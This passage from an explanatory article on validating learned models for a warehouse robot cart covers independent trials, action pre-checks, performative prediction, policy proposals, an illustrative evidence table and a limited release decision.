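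Engineers can also make a dangerous command safer by changing the surroundings. For example, they can test hard braking on a full cart in an empty hall with foam barriers, steel plates bolted to the cart's deck and nobody within reach. A stop that is 10 cm too long does no harm there, but in an aisle it could cause an injury that cannot be undone. The engineers can then raise the speed in small steps, writing down the forecast before each one and continuing only if the measured error is well inside the tolerance.

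### Who chooses the trials and measures the results

A model can help choose informative trials. In *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements*, Su (2026) asked a language model to find which factor in a small simulated environment caused a given result. The model needed an average of 2.95 queries when it could switch factors on and off, compared with 5.29 when it could only watch random changes.

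But the agent in Su's design also helps decide which observations count. It prioritizes changes that fit its expectations and treats unusual feedback with caution, although it may repeat an action to check. If the cart did this, it could dismiss a long stop as a measurement error. It would also have no reason to propose testing its load entry if that entry were wrong but held with high confidence.

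The cart's engineers could therefore use three lists of trials. For the first, they would use the network to find situations where its forecasts are uncertain. People who know about brakes, floors and warehouse accidents would write the second. The third would be drawn at random from all the conditions the claim permits. Only the third gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate across those conditions, because the other two are deliberately weighted towards difficult cases.

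Someone other than the developers should measure the results, using instruments that the network doesn't use. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a robotics team ran 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling evaluators which policy was running. Likewise, whoever takes the tape measurements should not know the cart's forecast. What counts as a failure must also be written down before the first trial.

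### Checking each action before it happens

A further safeguard checks every action just before the robot carries it out. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The network proposes five movements at a time, and a second network estimates whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the first network proposes another set, up to a limit of five.

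In simulation, this raised the average success rate across four sets of tasks from 30.79 to 37.62 per cent. With 10,000 attempts per set, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing randomly among several proposals made little difference, so the gain came from the check. The improvement was uneven, with success rising from 72.3 to 81.3 per cent on one set and from 1.1 to 4.0 per cent on another.

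Several features limit what the check can guarantee:

- It wrongly passed 2 per cent of unacceptable actions and rejected 4.9 per cent of acceptable ones. However, the correct answers came largely from another learned network's estimates of how well each action would turn out.
- It reuses features that a foundation model has already learned, so the proposal and the check can share an error.
- In 60 failed attempts, it still approved an average of 52 per cent of the proposed actions, compared with 84 per cent in 60 successful ones.
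- As in Verify2Act, the robot acts even if every proposal fails the check. It carries out the rejected one with the best predicted result.

The last rule keeps a simulated arm moving, but a cart among people should slow down or stop instead. The check is also too slow for the cart. It raised the average time per decision from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, and a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.65 metres in 1.10 seconds. A simple rule based on a separate scanner would be faster and share fewer faults with the network.

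### When the model changes its surroundings

Even a perfect trial tests a model only on data from before the model was widely used. *Performative prediction* is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. If families learn this and buy more books, the number of books no longer predicts success as it did.

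Let θ stand for the model and D(θ) for the data that arise once that model is in use. The error that matters is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

A test before release measures the model's error on data from an earlier situation, such as a warehouse where people drive the carts, so the result may not hold after release. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this problem arises whenever a prediction concerns people.

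Suppose in the first weeks someone steps in front of a cart once in 2,000 approaches, and the cart stops too late in 1 per cent of those cases. This gives one incident in 200,000 approaches. The staff then come to expect the carts to stop, and step out ten times as often. The rate rises to one in 20,000, even though the network and the brakes have not changed.

Retraining on the new data may not be enough, because the retrained model can change people's behaviour again. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates changes that the model causes from changes that would have happened anyway, such as seasonal ones. To tell these apart, the warehouse could introduce the carts in half of its aisles and compare the two halves through the holiday rush. People walk between the aisles, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be better than comparing November with August.

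### Validation for a use

In July 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief on world models by Zhang, Wald and colleagues. It concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment. Older benchmarks for generated video measure visual quality and smoothness. Newer ones test physical plausibility or usefulness to robots, but a model with weak physical reasoning can still score highly on them. The brief recommends rigorous field testing until better methods exist.

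This is an expert judgement, since the brief only surveys benchmarks and does not run them. The brief discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that its co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, a company that builds world models.

The brief also argues that safeguards should depend on where and how people use a model. It sorts world models into renderers that produce images, simulators that calculate how things behave, and planners that choose actions. But single networks increasingly do all three, so rules based on these types could become outdated, or developers could exploit them. For example, the same warehouse network might draw a preview of a new shelf layout or control a cart's brakes, and an error in its stopping distances would be dangerous only when it controls the brakes.

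Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes a framework in which the duty to validate a model begins once its output drives machinery, affects a safety decision or helps justify a certificate that other people depend on. Under this framework, whoever deploys the model must first establish that it is valid for that use, with real-world evidence if it learned in simulation.

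This approach is harder to use if the deployer can't access the network's internal activity, its training records or the developer's simulator. A warehouse company that uses the network only through a vendor's software can measure the cart's stops, but it can't run an internal intervention. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for public agencies and recommend independent evaluation, in which outsiders both choose the test conditions and run the tests. They also want a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took. For the cart, that record would show whether a bad stop began with a wrong estimate of the load or a wrong command.

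### The cart's evidence

Suppose the engineers have finished silent operation and the confined trials, and must decide whether the cart may work among people. The results here are invented, but they show how to record the evidence:

| Claim or assumption | Check | Source of the evidence | Depends on the model under test? | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The load is within 50 kg of the truth for any arrangement of stock | 40 shifts of silent operation, with heavy and light stock swapped halfway | Floor scales | No | Largest error 41 kg in 3,000 weighings at each of three loads | Unusual shifts. Forty clean ones limit the share of bad shifts only to about 7% |
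| Position is within 30 mm and heading within 1 degree for eight hours | The same 40 shifts | Ceiling cameras and surveyed floor markers | No | Largest errors 26 mm and 0.8 degrees | Tyres close to their wear limit |
| Forecasts hold for every permitted command | Random commands in the hall, with 3,000 full-force stops at each load over 30 shifts | Ceiling cameras and a tape measure | No | No errors above 100 mm when empty or half full. When full, 8 stops were over 100 mm too long, all after the fifth hour | Whether other loads would fail after heavier braking |
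| The brakes supply 900 newtons | Measurements at the start and end of each shift | Force gauge | No | 900 newtons when cold, as little as 720 when hot | Older brakes |
| Raising the represented load by 300 kg lengthens the forecast stop by 315 to 435 mm, and the policy brakes earlier | Internal interventions with controls | The network's response on recorded drives | Yes | 352 to 391 mm, with earlier braking. Random changes had little effect | Situations missing from the recordings |
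| The policy stops where it plans to | 10,000 runs in a learned simulator | A simulator trained on the drivers' records | Partly, through shared training records | No failures | Almost everything about full carts, because the simulator did not reproduce the 8 long stops |
| The cart stops before reaching a person | Dummies moved into the path of a half-full cart at 0.7 m/s, 300 times | Ceiling cameras | No | No contact | Failure rates below about 1%, and how real people behave |

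The fourth column affects how much weight each result deserves. The internal interventions depend on the model because they test what it uses, so the engineers should not treat them as evidence that the load is correct. The simulator's 10,000 clean runs count for little, although they look like the strongest result in the table.

### One refusal and one release

The engineers should not release the cart for the full claim, which covers loads of up to 600 kg at 1.5 metres per second. The fully loaded cart failed in 8 of 3,000 stops, or 2.7 per 1,000, and the claim allows one per 1,000. If the true rate were one per 1,000, eight or more failures would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. Pooling all three loads would give 8 failures in 9,000 stops, which appears to meet the limit but hides the fault in the full cart.

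They could justify a narrower release of two carts in one part of the warehouse for 30 days, at up to 0.7 metres per second and with loads of up to 300 kg. A separate scanner would trigger the brakes whenever someone came within 1.2 metres. If the hot brakes supply only 700 newtons, slightly less than the lowest measurement, a cart with the maximum load stops 39 mm beyond the forecast. A load error of 50 kg adds 14 mm and a position error adds 30 mm, for a total of about 83 mm, which is still within the tolerance. The cart needs about 25 cm to react and stop, far less than the 1.2 metres at which the scanner triggers the brakes.

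This release relies on measured forces, a wide margin and a scanner that works without the network. The 300 trials with dummies would not be enough alone, because they could still leave a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone who steps out, which would be unacceptable.

The engineers should write down what would reopen each decision:

- Retraining, new tyres, a new floor surface or 90 days' use ends the validity of the evidence, as the claim already states.
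- A stop more than 100 mm from the planned point, a load error above 50 kg or a brake force below 700 newtons takes the carts out of service until someone finds the cause.
- A third cart, a new area or a doubling in how often people step out requires a new assessment of behaviour in the aisles.
- Brakes that stay at full strength when hot, or a network that receives and uses brake temperature, would justify reconsidering the refusal. The engineers would then repeat the hall trials with a full cart.

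After any retraining, the team should compare the old and new networks case by case as well as on average. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the updated PlanTF passed 4 scenarios that the original had failed, but failed 12 that the original had passed.

Someone also needs the authority to act on these conditions. Stanford Law School's framework includes the question of who can stop a deployment when its evidence proves inadequate. California's regulator can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define the term. The warehouse can be more exact by authorizing a named person who is not responsible for delivery targets to stop the carts as soon as any listed limit is crossed.
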